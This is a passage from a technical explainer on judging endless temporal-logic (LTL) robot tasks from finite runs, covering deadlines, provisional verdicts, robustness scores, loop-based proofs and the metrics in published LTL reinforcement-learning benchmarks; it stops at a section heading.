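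If k is chosen from a run's data, the deadline can be tested only on other runs or on later parts of the same run. In the ten-step trace, for example, the longest gap is four steps, which suggests k = 5, but that trace is certain to meet the deadline because k was chosen to fit it.

Deadlines also require more computation. Checking one means counting the steps since the last blue, and an agent that plans around the deadline needs that count in its state. With two colours and a deadline of k for each, the counters alone can take up to k² combinations of values.

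### Provisional verdicts

Another option is to keep the formula but allow verdicts that later steps may overturn. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, set four demands on any logic for monitoring. X φ should normally be true only if a next step exists and satisfies φ, and a formula and its negation should get opposite verdicts. The logic should never return "true" or "false" while the other outcome is still possible, and it should return the verdict as soon as only one outcome remains. No logic with just two truth values can avoid premature verdicts. LTL3, which adds "unknown", fails only the demand about negation, because it can give "unknown" to both a formula and its negation. It also gives the same "unknown" to a run in which every request has been answered and to one with a request pending.

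Their logic RV-LTL keeps the definite verdicts of LTL3. Where LTL3 gives "unknown", RV-LTL evaluates the formula as if the trace were complete, essentially as LTLf does, and returns "presumably true" or "presumably false". The table shows the verdict RV-LTL would give if the recording stopped at each step of the ten-step trace, and all the entries are presumptive.

| Step | Label | GF blue | GF green | GF blue ∧ GF green | G(blue → F green) |
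|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∅ | false | false | false | true |
| 1 | {blue} | true | false | false | false |
| 2 | {blue} | true | false | false | false |
| 3 | ∅ | false | false | false | false |
| 4 | {green} | false | true | false | true |
| 5 | {green} | false | true | false | true |
| 6 | ∅ | false | false | false | true |
| 7 | {blue} | true | false | false | false |
| 8 | ∅ | false | false | false | false |
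| 9 | {green} | false | true | false | true |

The last column is informative because it is "false" exactly when the agent has visited blue but has not yet reached green afterwards. The columns for GF blue and GF green only repeat the current label. Amjad and colleagues make the same complaint about a light that blinks on and off forever, because whether "on infinitely often" is presumably true depends on when the observer stops watching. For the patrol as a whole, the verdict is "presumably false" at every step, however many perfect rounds the agent completes.

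In *An Asymptotically Correct Finite Path Semantics for LTL*, Morgenstern, Gesell and Schneider found this failure in a specification with two kinds of request that are answered alternately, and they also found the opposite failure. FG blue ∨ FG ¬blue requires the robot to settle either inside blue or outside it. A robot that alternates forever violates the formula, yet the RV-LTL verdict is "presumably true" at every step, because the last label always fits one of the two disjuncts. Their remedy is a separate set of provisional verdicts for each class of property. On a run that satisfies a recurrence property, the right verdict then appears infinitely often, and on a run that satisfies a persistence property, the wrong one appears only finitely often. This is an improvement in the limit, but someone with a finite recording can't tell whether the current verdict is right.

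The verdicts above ignore how the robot has behaved so far. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) uses that behavior to predict whether the specification will be satisfied. In one of its examples, a system receives a request at cycle 1 and grants it at cycle 3, then receives another at cycle 4 and has not granted it by cycle 7, when the trace ends. In a second trace, the requests at cycles 1 and 4 are each granted two cycles later, and a new request arrives at cycle 7, the final cycle. RV-LTL gives both traces the verdict "presumably false". Bartocci and colleagues compare the open wait with the longest wait that ended in a grant, so they presume a violation in the first trace and satisfaction in the second, as most engineers would. Their method assumes that the longest successful wait has already occurred. This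 assumption is weak after two requests and more reasonable after two thousand.

### Scores instead of verdicts

For robots with continuous positions, a formula can yield a number instead of a truth value. Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, use truncated LTL, which evaluates formulas on finite sequences of states and builds them from inequalities such as f(s) < c. The score, or robustness, of that inequality at step t is the margin c − f(sₜ). The other rules are:

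- the score of φ ∧ ψ is the smaller of the two scores, and that of φ ∨ ψ the larger;
- ρ(G φ) = min over t of ρ(φ, t), the worst moment of the run;
- ρ(F φ) = max over t of ρ(φ, t), the best moment of the run.

A run with a positive score satisfies the formula, and a run with a negative score violates it. Signal temporal logic, a widely used relative, works the same way but attaches a time interval to each operator and takes the minimum or maximum over that interval.

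In an example from Li and colleagues, s must eventually lie between 5 and 10, and the run is 11, 6, 7. The margins at the three steps are −1, 1 and 2, so "eventually" scores 2, while "always" would score −1. If the last two readings are swapped, the margins become −1, 2 and 1, and both scores stay the same. On this swapped run, the GF score is the lowest of the best margins from each step onwards (2, 2, 1), which is 1. The FG score is the highest of the worst margins from each step onwards (−1, 1, 1), which is also 1. Both equal the margin at the last step, so GF and FG collapse in the scores as they do in LTLf. A deadline avoids this. "Within every two consecutive steps" scores 2 here, because each pair of steps contains the margin of 2.

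This matters if the score serves as a reward. Suppose the blue and green zones are discs of radius 1 with centres 6 apart. The score for GF blue ∧ GF green is the smaller of the two margins at the last step. Its highest value is −2, reached midway between the zones. An agent that maximises this score will learn to finish at that midpoint, and it gains nothing by patrolling.

Even for well-chosen formulas, a robustness score measures the margin by which a run satisfies or violates the formula, not the probability that the policy satisfies it. Li and colleagues train for the highest expected robustness. By that measure, a policy that scores 5 on half its runs and −1 on the other half averages 2 and beats a policy that always scores 1, even though it fails half the time. They also replace min and max with smooth approximations so that gradients exist. With their smoothness parameter at 10, the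 approximate score of "eventually" over 100 steps can exceed the true one by up to 0.46, so a small positive value no longer guarantees satisfaction.

### Operators that expire

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives each temporal operator a random time limit. In geometric LTL (GLTL), an operator expires at each step with probability 1 − μ, so it lasts 1/(1 − μ) steps on average. F[μ] blue succeeds if the robot reaches blue before the operator expires. G[μ] ¬yellow succeeds if the operator expires before the robot enters yellow. One advantage over fixed deadlines is that GLTL needs no step counter, because the chance of expiry is the same at every step.

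They designed GLTL for learning. If a robot has a fixed chance ε of entering yellow at each step after the first, G ¬yellow has satisfaction probability 1 when ε is zero and 0 when ε is anything else, so a tiny error in estimating ε can be disastrous. G[μ] ¬yellow has probability

(1 − μ) / (1 − μ + με),

which changes gradually. With μ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001 it is about 0.99.

The drawback is that late events hardly count. An operator is still active at step t with probability μᵗ, which for μ = 0.9 is 35 per cent at step 10 and 0.5 per cent at step 50. A robot that drives into yellow at step 40 on every run therefore satisfies G[0.9] ¬yellow with probability 0.985. A robot that starts in yellow on 1.5 per cent of its runs and otherwise never enters it has the same satisfaction probability. Under ordinary LTL, the first robot would satisfy G ¬yellow with probability 0 and the second with probability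 0.985.

The same fading means that a finite run nearly settles the score. For a formula with one such operator, everything after the first n steps can change a run's score by at most μⁿ. With μ = 0.99, 500 steps fix the score to within 0.7 percentage points. A larger μ gives later behaviour more weight and requires longer runs, so choosing μ is difficult in much the same way as choosing k. Littman and colleagues also describe a non-random version by Almagor and colleagues, in which an "eventually" formula scores lower the longer it takes to come true.

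### What training code does at the cut-off

Training in episodes requires a rule for formulas that are still undecided when an episode ends. *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (Xu and Fekri, 2022), which presents a method for agents that follow new LTL instructions, is unusually explicit about its rule. The agent receives a positive reward when progression turns the formula into "true" and an equal penalty when it turns the formula into "false". For formulas that may never become either, the method gives the reward "after a very large but finite number of steps", which is the maximum episode length. If the agent has not entered the lake by then, G ¬lake counts as satisfied.

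Rewarding an agent if it has not falsified the specification by the end of the episode is sensible for a prohibition. This replaces "never" with "not during the episode", and a long episode makes the two similar for many agents, though an agent heading straight for the lake at the last step still gets the full reward. The rule does not work for GF blue, because no prefix falsifies that formula and a robot that never moved would be rewarded. An endless task needs a different rule, such as a deadline or a count of completed rounds.

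### Should the specification be bounded?

There is a good case for adding time bounds to the specification. Real robots operate for a limited time, so nobody needs blue to recur forever. GF blue is also too weak for most purposes, since a robot that returns to blue once a century satisfies it. If a delivery is useless after ten minutes, the actual requirement is "within ten minutes", and "eventually" was only a convenient approximation. A finite run can also show that a robot violates a bounded requirement, which is impossible for GF blue alone.

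The main objection is that someone has to choose the numbers. People often write GF blue because they don't know how long the robot will run or how far apart the zones will be. Unlike a fixed k, that formula applies unchanged to every room and every length of deployment. With a fixed end point N, training also gives an agent that can observe the time step no incentive to leave itself in a good position at step N, so it may arrive with a flat battery. If the deployment then runs longer than planned, the specification places no requirements on the steps after N.

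Bounds seem clearly right where the task itself supplies a deadline. Where it doesn't, it is safer to keep GF blue as the requirement and use a bounded formula only as a test, with k fixed before the runs. A missed deadline is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a violation, because the robot may only have been slow. Even if the robot meets every deadline in a run, it may later stop returning.

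## When does a repeated loop prove that a behaviour continues for ever?

Bounds, provisional verdicts and scores all change the requirement. Another option is to keep GF blue ∧ GF green ∧ G ¬yellow as it is and add knowledge about the system. Someone who knows how the agent and the environment work can rule out many continuations of a recording. If nothing in the system is random and it returns exactly to an earlier state, only one continuation is possible.

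The condition has to be the closed-loop state, which is everything that determines the future of agent and environment together. For the patrolling robot, this includes position, heading and speed, the contents of the agent's memory, and the state of the Büchi automaton if the policy depends on it. In a deterministic system, a fixed function f maps the closed-loop state xₜ at step t to the next state, so xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ). If xᵢ = xⱼ for some i < j, applying f to both sides gives xᵢ₊₁ = xⱼ₊₁, applying it again gives xᵢ₊₂ = xⱼ₊₂, and so on. The infinite run therefore consists of steps 0 to i − 1, followed by steps i to j − 1 repeated for ever. Computer scientists call such a run a lasso.

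Once a run has closed a loop, it satisfies the specification if the automaton makes an accepting visit somewhere in the loop, because every repetition includes that visit. Otherwise the automaton never makes another accepting visit, and the run violates the specification. For example, if a robot stands still on bare floor and nothing in its closed-loop state changes, it has closed a loop one step long. This refutes GF blue, which a finite trace alone cannot do.

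### A patrol on six cells

Take a room of six cells:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | blue | bare floor | green |
| Bottom row | bare floor (start) | yellow | bare floor |

The robot moves one cell per step. It moves up from the bottom row. In the top row, it moves right if the automaton is in "green due" and left otherwise. The policy and the room are deterministic, and the agent has no memory beyond the automaton state, so the closed-loop state consists of the cell and the automaton state.

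| Step | Cell | Label | Automaton state | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bottom left | ∅ | blue due | up |
| 1 | top left | {blue} | green due | right |
| 2 | top middle | ∅ | green due | right |
| 3 | top right | {green} | round complete | left |
| 4 | top middle | ∅ | blue due | left |
| 5 | top left | {blue} | green due | right |

Steps 1 and 5 have the same cell and automaton state, so the robot will repeat steps 1 to 4 for ever. The loop contains an accepting visit at step 3, and yellow never occurs in the run. These six rows therefore prove that the endless run satisfies the whole specification.

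The robot is in the top middle cell at steps 2 and 4, but it moves right the first time and left the second because the automaton state has changed. Comparing cells alone would wrongly suggest a loop through green that never returns to blue.

Comparing automaton states alone doesn't prove that a behaviour continues for ever either. *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (Bagatella, Krause and Martius, 2024) describes a farming robot that must keep returning to two fields and never enter a third, and whose automaton accepts the path that repeats states 0, 1, 2 for ever. But a recording of 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 doesn't show that the pattern will continue, because the robot may be in a different place each time the automaton returns to state 0.

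The proof covers the recorded start and any other start whose closed-loop state appears in the table. A robot starting in the top left cell begins in the state at step 1, and one starting in the top middle cell begins in the state at step 4. The proof doesn't cover starts in the top right or bottom right cell, because the robot is never in either cell during the run while the automaton is in "blue due". The policy does succeed from those cells, but showing this requires another run or examining the policy's rule.

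### Why this does not contradict the limits on prefixes

The six labels in the table are still neither a good prefix nor a bad one, because those definitions cover every possible sequence of further labels, including one with yellow at step 6. The lasso argument covers only the continuations that this system can produce. It can prove more because it assumes that the system is deterministic and that the recorded state includes everything that affects the future. A recording can show that an assumption is false, for instance if the same state leads to two different successors, but it cannot prove that both are true.

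Model checking has used loops as finite evidence about endless runs since the 1990s. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (1999) introduced bounded model checking in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*. The method searches a system's model for a violating run that fits into k steps, then raises k if it finds none. They observed that a finite run can represent an endless one if the model allows a step from the run's last state back to an earlier one. Without such a step, a finite run on which p has always held is not a witness for G p.

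Their introductory example is a three-bit shift register that should eventually be empty. They planted an error that feeds in a 1 instead of a 0 at every shift. The search finds a run that starts with all three bits set to 1 and stays there, and this short loop refutes the claim that the register is eventually empty.

The models in this kind of search are often nondeterministic, so a loop shows only that the system *can* repeat it for ever. That is enough to expose an error, because one bad run refutes a claim about all runs. To conclude from a recording that an agent *will* keep patrolling, we also need determinism.

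### How soon a loop must close

If the environment has N states, the agent's memory has M and the automaton has Q, the closed loop has at most K = N × M × Q states. The K + 1 states x₀ to x_K therefore cannot all be different, so the first repetition comes by step K. In a finite deterministic system, a recording of K steps is thus always enough to decide whether the run satisfies the formula. For the room above, K is 6 × 1 × 4 = 24, and the first repetition came at step 5.

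Biere and colleagues give a similar bound for model checking. If a finite model has any run that satisfies a formula f, it has a satisfying lasso with at most as many steps as the number of states times 2 to the power of the formula's length. Vardi and Wolper had earlier shown that such a lasso exists. *A Short Counterexample Property for Safety and Liveness Verification* (2016) recounts their result and notes that it does not apply directly to systems with infinitely many states.

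Finite systems can also take too long to repeat. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* (Biere, Heljanko and colleagues, 2006) mentions a binary counter, which takes exponentially more steps to loop as bits are added. If an agent receives a 32-bit count of the steps so far, its closed-loop state cannot recur for about 4.3 billion steps, even if the robot's path repeats every four steps. A tester can leave the counter out of the state only after showing that it has no effect on the agent's actions. A neural network that carries 64 numbers of 32 bits each from step to step has 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible memory states. A loop may still close early, but the number of possible states no longer gives a useful limit on how long that takes.

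### Where the assumptions fail

Many trained agents, including the one that Jackermeier and Abate trained, draw their actions at random. The same closed-loop state can then lead to different successors, so returning to it doesn't prove that the loop will repeat. Testers can make the agent always take its most probable action, but any proof from a loop then applies only to that deterministic version. Random disturbances in the environment cause the same problem.

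Hidden state is harder to notice. Suppose a robot's battery loses 2 per cent of a full charge per round and the log records only position, heading and speed. After five rounds every logged number may match, but the battery is at 90 per cent, so the full state has not repeated. The robot will stop after 50 rounds. The agent's memory can be hidden too, since a video or a plotted path doesn't show the internal values of a neural network. Rounded logs are also insufficient, because in the definition that Biere, Heljanko and colleagues use, two states are equal only if every bit agrees.

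A simulator's randomness usually comes from a deterministic algorithm. If we count the random-number generator's internal state as part of the closed-loop state, the whole simulation is deterministic and the lasso argument applies. But if the simulator draws numbers at every step, the closed-loop state cannot recur before the generator's state does, and the Mersenne Twister, Python's standard generator, repeats only after 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1 draws. A loop can still close in simulators that use the generator only to place the zones at the start of an episode, because the generator's state then stays fixed.

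Even an exact loop in a simulator proves that the behaviour continues for ever only in that simulator. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, tested a published controller, a short formula for swinging up a pendulum and keeping it upright. With the original simulator settings, the pendulum settled upright from all 100 starting angles they sampled. When they halved the time step, or kept the original step but changed the numerical method, some runs oscillated instead. They proved that never-ending oscillations exist for the changed method and for several still smaller time steps.

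### Paths that nearly close

A robot with real-valued coordinates has infinitely many states, so the counting argument fails and the robot may never return to exactly the same state. Computers round the coordinates to finitely many values, but too many for the bound to be useful. A recording typically shows a path that comes back very close to an earlier state.

Consider an invented example. On its first lap a robot clips the edge of the blue zone with 0.30 units to spare, and each lap lies 0.01 units further out than the one before. On lap n the margin is

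0.30 − 0.01(n − 1).

By lap 5 the path has moved by 0.04 units. In a figure that draws an 8-unit-wide room 8 centimetres wide, this shift is 0.4 millimetres, roughly the thickness of the drawn line, so the five laps look like one closed curve. The margin reaches zero on lap 31, and the robot misses blue from lap 32 onwards.

Now suppose the shift shrinks by 10 per cent per lap, from 0.01 to 0.009, 0.0081 and so on. The shifts add up to 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.10, so the margin never falls below 0.20 and the robot reaches blue on every lap. After five laps this path has moved by 0.034 units. In the figure, the two robots' fifth laps differ by less than a tenth of a millimetre, although one robot satisfies GF blue and the other violates it.

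More precise measurements would distinguish these two cases but would not prove how either continues, because a drift that shrinks for five laps could start growing on the sixth.

### From a near-return to a proof

A return map, also called a Poincaré map, describes how one lap leads to the next. If x is the closed-loop state when the robot crosses a line drawn across its path, the return map P takes x to the state at the next crossing. A state with P(x) = x lies on an exactly periodic path.

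A proof is possible if P brings nearby states closer together. Let x₀ be the first recorded crossing. Suppose that, for some ρ < 1, P shrinks the distance between any two states within r of x₀ at least by the factor ρ, and that the first lap shifts the crossing by at most (1 − ρ)r. For any x within r of x₀,

|P(x) − x₀| ≤ |P(x) − P(x₀)| + |P(x₀) − x₀| ≤ ρr + (1 − ρ)r = r,

so every later crossing also stays within r of x₀. With ρ = 0.9 and a first shift of 0.01, r = 0.10 is enough, which is the total drift of the second robot. The proof still requires a check that every lap from this set of states visits blue and green and avoids yellow. It also requires the factor ρ to hold for all states in the set, which the recorded laps cannot establish.

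Engineers often use a local version of this test, computing the derivative of P at the periodic state and checking that all its eigenvalues have absolute value below 1. *Notions, Stability, Existence, and Robustness of Limit Cycles in Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2022) covers systems that combine smooth motion with sudden jumps, such as a foot hitting the ground. It proves that a periodic path there attracts nearby runs exactly when its crossing point is an attracting fixed point of P. Neither result shows how close a run must be to be attracted, so a tester cannot use them to tell whether a recorded run is close enough.

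Cyranka and colleagues used near-periodic runs of learned controllers to prove that exact periodic orbits exist. They write a system of equations requiring each state to lead to the next and the last to lead back to the first. The recorded run solves these equations approximately. They prove that a correction step, similar to Newton's method, is a contraction close to the recorded run, which guarantees an exact solution there. To control rounding errors, they use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with an interval certain to contain the true value. The method worked even for a deep network trained to swing up a pole on a cart, although the proof holds for a time step up to 2 per cent smaller than the nominal one. They believe this was the first such proof for a deep network controller.

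A run near a periodic orbit may not follow it for ever. In one pendulum example, the run followed an unstable periodic orbit and stayed away from the upright position for a whole 1,000-step episode. When the simulation continued, the pendulum settled upright after roughly 1,400 steps. Anyone who had taken the episode for a permanent loop would have wrongly concluded that the controller never succeeds from that starting state.

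An invariant tube avoids this problem because it encloses all possible runs from a set of starts. Madabushi, Harapanahalli and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots*, computed one for a simplified two-legged walker with four state variables. They begin with an ellipsoid of states at the start of a stride and compute a set that contains every state reachable from it during that stride. If all the states after the foot lands lie inside the original ellipsoid, every later stride stays in the same tube. *Generation of bounded invariants via stroboscopic set-valued maps* (2020) uses the same idea with balls around a trajectory, looking for a time T such that the ball lies inside the ball from T earlier.

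Madabushi and colleagues needed 19.56 seconds for their walker. They cite 17.7 minutes and about 36 hours for two older methods on another four-variable walker, but caution that the figures are not directly comparable. They also simulated 100 runs of 15 strides each from the edge of the starting ellipsoid, and all stayed in the tube. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers every start in the ellipsoid and every later stride. The theorem assumes exact solutions of the tube's equations, but their software approximates them in small time steps, so a fully rigorous proof would also have to bound that error.

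They have not proved that the walker's strides converge to a periodic gait. This wouldn't matter for a patrol, because if every path through the tube visits blue and green and none touches yellow, the specification holds even if the robot never repeats a lap exactly.

### Random systems with finitely many states

When actions or the environment are random, returning to a state no longer determines the rest of the run. In a finite system, though, knowing which transitions are possible can still be enough to prove that a behaviour recurs with probability one. Fixing the policy turns the product of environment, memory and automaton into a Markov chain, in which each closed-loop state has fixed probabilities for the next one. A bottom strongly connected component of this chain is a set of states that can all reach one another and that a run cannot leave once it enters.

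Katoen (2018), in lecture notes on *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, proves that a run of a finite Markov chain enters a bottom component with probability one and then visits every state in that component infinitely often. This is because if the run keeps returning to state s, and some path from s to t has probability p > 0, the chance of failing to take that path on n separate attempts is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. If the bottom component contains an accepting state, the run therefore visits that state infinitely often with probability one. From a given start, the satisfaction probability is 1 exactly when every reachable bottom component contains an accepting state.

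Suppose that each move in the six-cell example fails with probability 0.1, leaving the robot where it is. The old loop had four closed-loop states. There is now a fifth, the top right cell with "blue due", which occurs when the robot gets stuck on green for a step. The robot can reach each of these five states from any other and cannot leave the set, so they form a bottom component. The robot enters this component when it first reaches blue. Because the component contains the accepting state "round complete", the robot then satisfies the specification with probability one.

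Now suppose that moves never fail in that way, but that each move from the top middle cell has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sending the robot down into yellow. The robot can now leave the loop, and the only bottom component consists of states in which the automaton is in "failed". The satisfaction probability drops to zero, as it does for a robot that strays on 1 per cent of its rounds. Yet the robot still has about an 82 per cent chance of completing 100 laps (200 crossings of that cell) without a slip. A recording may not contain the transitions that determine whether the observed states form a bottom component.

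Known transitions can even contradict what a run seems to show. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) gives an example with the persistence formula FG P, in which one bottom component includes a state f where P holds and a state g where it fails. A run may stay in f for a thousand steps and appear to have settled, but with probability one it will visit g infinitely often and so violate the formula. The paper mainly addresses the harder case in which an observer does not know the transitions and has to infer the components from a trace.

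For a finite chain, these probability-one results depend only on which transitions are possible. For an infinite chain, they can also depend on the exact probabilities. Katoen's example is a random walk on the numbers 0, 1, 2, …, which at each step moves away from 0 with probability p and towards it otherwise. If p is at most 1/2, the walk returns to 0 infinitely often with probability one. If p is greater than 1/2, that probability is zero, although the possible transitions are the same. A robot pushed around a continuous room by random disturbances can behave either way, so a map of its possible moves is not enough to prove that it keeps returning to blue.

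## What do published trajectory plots and scores show about endless tasks?

Papers that present agents for endless LTL tasks typically offer plots of a few trajectories and tables of average scores as evidence, rather than closed loops or invariant tubes. Jackermeier and Abate publish both plots and scores for DeepLTL, so a reader can compare the two. They test it on a robot moving in ZoneEnv, a walled plane with eight circular zones in four colours. The simulator places the zones and the robot at random at the start of each episode and ends the episode if the robot touches a wall.

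### Three tasks drawn as paths

In an appendix, Jackermeier and Abate show three rows of example paths through ZoneEnv, with one task per row.

The task in the top row is F(yellow ∧ (¬green U blue)), which requires the robot to be in yellow at some point and get from there to blue without entering green. This is a guarantee property, so a path from a yellow zone to a blue one that avoids green is enough to satisfy it.

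The specification in the middle row is GF yellow ∧ GF blue ∧ G ¬green, the running example with different colours. A path that enters green violates it, but one that moves back and forth between yellow and blue leaves it undecided.

The task in the bottom row is FG blue ∧ G ¬magenta. A plotted path could settle it only by entering magenta, which violates the task, because ending in blue or on bare floor doesn't decide FG blue.

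Jackermeier and Abate write that such plots "qualitatively confirm that DeepLTL produces the desired behaviour". The plots in the top row can confirm this for the runs they show, but those in the other two rows can confirm the desired behaviour only up to the point where the line stops.

### What the line leaves out

A path drawn on a floor plan has no time axis. If a robot drives into a blue region and parks, the line looks the same whether the recording continues for ten more steps or five hundred. Path plots are therefore least informative about persistence tasks, where what matters is how long the robot stays. Patrols are also hard to judge from these plots, because later laps lie on top of earlier ones and thirty laps can look like three.

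The direction of travel can matter too. The formula in the top row requires yellow before blue, but a line between the two zones could show either order unless the plot marks the start. In another figure, Jackermeier and Abate mark the start with an orange diamond, which makes the direction clear as long as the path doesn't cross itself too often.

The captions of DeepLTL's endless-task plots name the tasks but don't give the number of steps, the random seed or the rule for choosing the runs. *PlatoLTL* does state that its example trajectories, for both finite and endless tasks, are "truncated to the first 4 subgoals". For a patrol between two zones, four subgoals are two rounds, so the plotted line ends there even if the robot kept going.

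How the plotted runs were selected matters as much as how long they are. Jackermeier and Abate built one ZoneEnv layout to test planning around a prohibition, with the finite task ¬blue U (green ∨ yellow) ∧ F magenta. The caption of the plots describes DeepLTL's runs as satisfying the specification. Over five training runs with different random seeds and 100 episodes each, DeepLTL succeeded 79.6 per cent of the time. Four runs drawn at random would all succeed with a probability of about 40 per cent, so a row of successes could easily be a fair sample, but the runs could also have been picked because they succeeded. Readers can use the success rate to judge how representative the plots are, but they can't do this for endless tasks, which have no success rate.

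Plotted runs of an endless task with a prohibition can mislead more. In a later benchmark, DeepLTL entered a forbidden zone in 34 per cent of long runs. Four complete runs chosen at random would all avoid the zone only about 19 per cent of the time, but all four would avoid it much more often in their first two rounds. A caption would remove most of the doubt if it stated which runs are plotted and for how many steps, for example "the first four evaluation episodes, drawn to step 1,000".

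### The scores beside the plots

For endless tasks, Jackermeier and Abate compare DeepLTL with GCRL-LTL, which they describe as the only earlier method that can handle such tasks. The averages below come from five seeds with 500 episodes each.

| Task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GF blue ∧ GF green | 3.14 | 4.16 | completed rounds per episode |
| GF blue ∧ GF green ∧ GF yellow ∧ G ¬magenta | 1.31 | 1.71 | completed rounds per episode |
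| FG blue | 265.53 | 562.81 | steps in blue after committing to stay |

These numbers are good evidence that DeepLTL makes faster progress than GCRL-LTL. They are also evidence that the agent repeats its task, which a single plotted lap would not show. But an average of 1.71 rounds could mean that nearly every episode had one or two rounds, or that half of them had three or four and the rest had none. The published standard deviation of 0.23 doesn't show which, because it measures the spread between seeds rather than between episodes. The score for the second task also comes without a violation rate, so a reader can't tell how often the robot entered magenta.

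Jackermeier and Abate start counting at different points for the two persistence scores. DeepLTL's count starts when the agent takes the automaton's jump, which commits it to staying in blue. GCRL-LTL has no such action, so its count starts when the robot first enters blue, even if the robot is only passing through a corner on its way somewhere else.

In the results, Jackermeier and Abate write that DeepLTL "can successfully handle ω-regular tasks", where ω-regular tasks are the endless specifications that Büchi automata can express. That is fair if "handle" means accepting such a task and making repeated progress on it. The abstract makes the stronger claim that the agent can "zero-shot satisfy a wide range of finite- and infinite-horizon specifications", where "zero-shot" means without training on the specification in question. The success rates support this claim for the finite tasks.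 For the endless tasks, an observer could not check whether any run satisfied the specification, and 4.16 rounds is not an estimate of the satisfaction probability.

### How long does "forever" last?

The caption of DeepLTL's table of rounds doesn't state the episode length, and a count of rounds means little without it. The finite tasks allow a rough estimate, since DeepLTL needed about 203 steps on average to reach blue and then green while avoiding other colours until it reached blue. At that pace, 4.16 rounds take around 850 steps, which would fit the 1,000-step maximum that two later papers give for ZoneEnv.

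In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) introduce GenZ-LTL, a method that gives the policy only its current subgoal and treats prohibitions as hard constraints during training. They run endless tasks for ten times the training length because nobody can simulate an infinite trajectory. These runs last 10,000 steps in ZoneEnv and 750 in LetterWorld, a seven-by-seven grid with letters instead of zones.

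Guo and colleagues test DeepLTL, among other methods, on the second task in the table above. It averages 15.73 rounds in their tests, compared with 1.71 in the table, but their runs last 10,000 steps. That is 1.57 rounds per 1,000 steps, close to the earlier score if the earlier episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so the higher score does not mean the agent became nine times better. They also report a violation rate, which shows that DeepLTL entered magenta in 38 per cent of the longer runs. They average the rounds only over runs that stayed out of magenta, which is another difference between the two scores.

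*PlatoLTL* stops its evaluations at 2,000 steps, which is two minutes of walking for its simulated four-legged robot. *Skill Machines* (Tasse and colleagues, 2024), which combines learned skills to carry out new temporal-logic tasks, scores tasks to "repeat forever" in episodes of at most 50 steps. That may be enough to show a few repetitions in a small environment, but it is too short to reveal a fault that first appears on the hundredth repetition.

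When evaluating a policy, Guo and colleagues always execute the mean of its action distribution instead of sampling actions, which they describe as standard practice. Their rates therefore apply only to this deterministic version of the agent, and most of the variation between episodes presumably comes from the layout and the starting position.

### Counting runs that never finish

SpecRLBench, published in April 2026, defines its metrics more carefully than most. For finite tasks, Guo and colleagues sort runs into those that satisfied the specification, those that violated its safety part, and "others", which ran out of time. For endless tasks, they set the success rate to zero by definition, so every run counts as either a violation or one of the "others".

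The violation, others and success rates correspond closely to the three verdicts of LTL3. They are the shares of runs with the verdicts "false", "unknown" and "true", respectively. No finite run of these tasks can receive the verdict "true", so a success rate of zero doesn't mean that the agents failed. An others rate of 0.96 is compatible with excellent behaviour, but a high others rate is also compatible with doing nothing, since a robot that never moves from bare floor has a violation rate of zero and therefore an others rate of 1.

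The benchmark therefore also reports the average number of accepting visits. Guo and colleagues take this average only over runs without a violation and describe it as a secondary measure of efficiency. The table gives the ZoneEnv results from five seeds with 100 runs each. Each entry covers three formulas that have the same shape but different colours. The recurrence formulas include GF blue ∧ GF green ∧ G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta), and the persistence formulas include FG yellow with a ban on the other three colours.

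| Method | Recurrence: visits | Recurrence: violation rate | Persistence: visits | Persistence: violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCRL-LTL | 30.33 | 0.46 | 2,047.71 | 0.23 |
| DeepLTL | 44.64 | 0.34 | 7,039.35 | 0.17 |
| GenZ-LTL | 54.91 | 0.04 | 8,042.12 | 0.04 |

The violation rates are the strongest finding, firmer than anything a visit count could establish. Each violation is a bad prefix, meaning that no continuation of the run can satisfy the specification. On recurrence tasks, DeepLTL violated its prohibition in about a third of the runs and GenZ-LTL in about one in 25. These rates apply to the run length tested, and extending them to longer runs requires further assumptions.

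SpecRLBench gives maximum episode lengths of 75 steps for its letter grid and 1,000 for ZoneEnv. Its persistence scores above 7,000 must come from longer runs, and a length of 10,000 steps, as in the GenZ-LTL evaluation, would be consistent with them. If the runs were that long, DeepLTL took about 224 steps per round in its clean recurrence runs and GenZ-LTL took about 182.

### Averages over the survivors

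Leaving out the runs with violations makes sense, because a patrol that has entered a forbidden zone can no longer satisfy the specification, but each method's average then covers a different set of rooms. Suppose half the rooms are easy, with the blue and green zones close together, and half are hard, with a forbidden yellow zone between them. A careless robot completes 60 rounds in every easy room and enters yellow in every hard one. A careful robot never enters yellow, and completes 60 rounds in each easy room and 30 in each hard one. Over their clean runs, the careless robot averages 60 rounds and the careful robot 45.

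In this example, the violation rates of 0.5 and 0 show which robot is careless, so a reader needs both the violation rate and the average number of visits. Another option is to combine them by counting a run with a violation as zero visits. This lowers DeepLTL's recurrence average from 44.64 to about 29 and GenZ-LTL's from 54.91 to about 53, so GenZ-LTL's lead grows from 23 per cent to roughly 80 per cent. Neither way of averaging is wrong, but the visit column alone makes the two methods look much closer than they are.

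The persistence averages can hide a similar mixture. In a run of 10,000 steps, a robot that reached its zone within a few hundred steps and stayed there would score more than 9,500. GenZ-LTL's average of 8,042 could mean that all its clean runs settled late, or that about four fifths settled early and the rest never settled. The average can't distinguish between these cases, although the second would be much stronger evidence that the robot doesn't reliably satisfy FG yellow.

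### What counts as one visit

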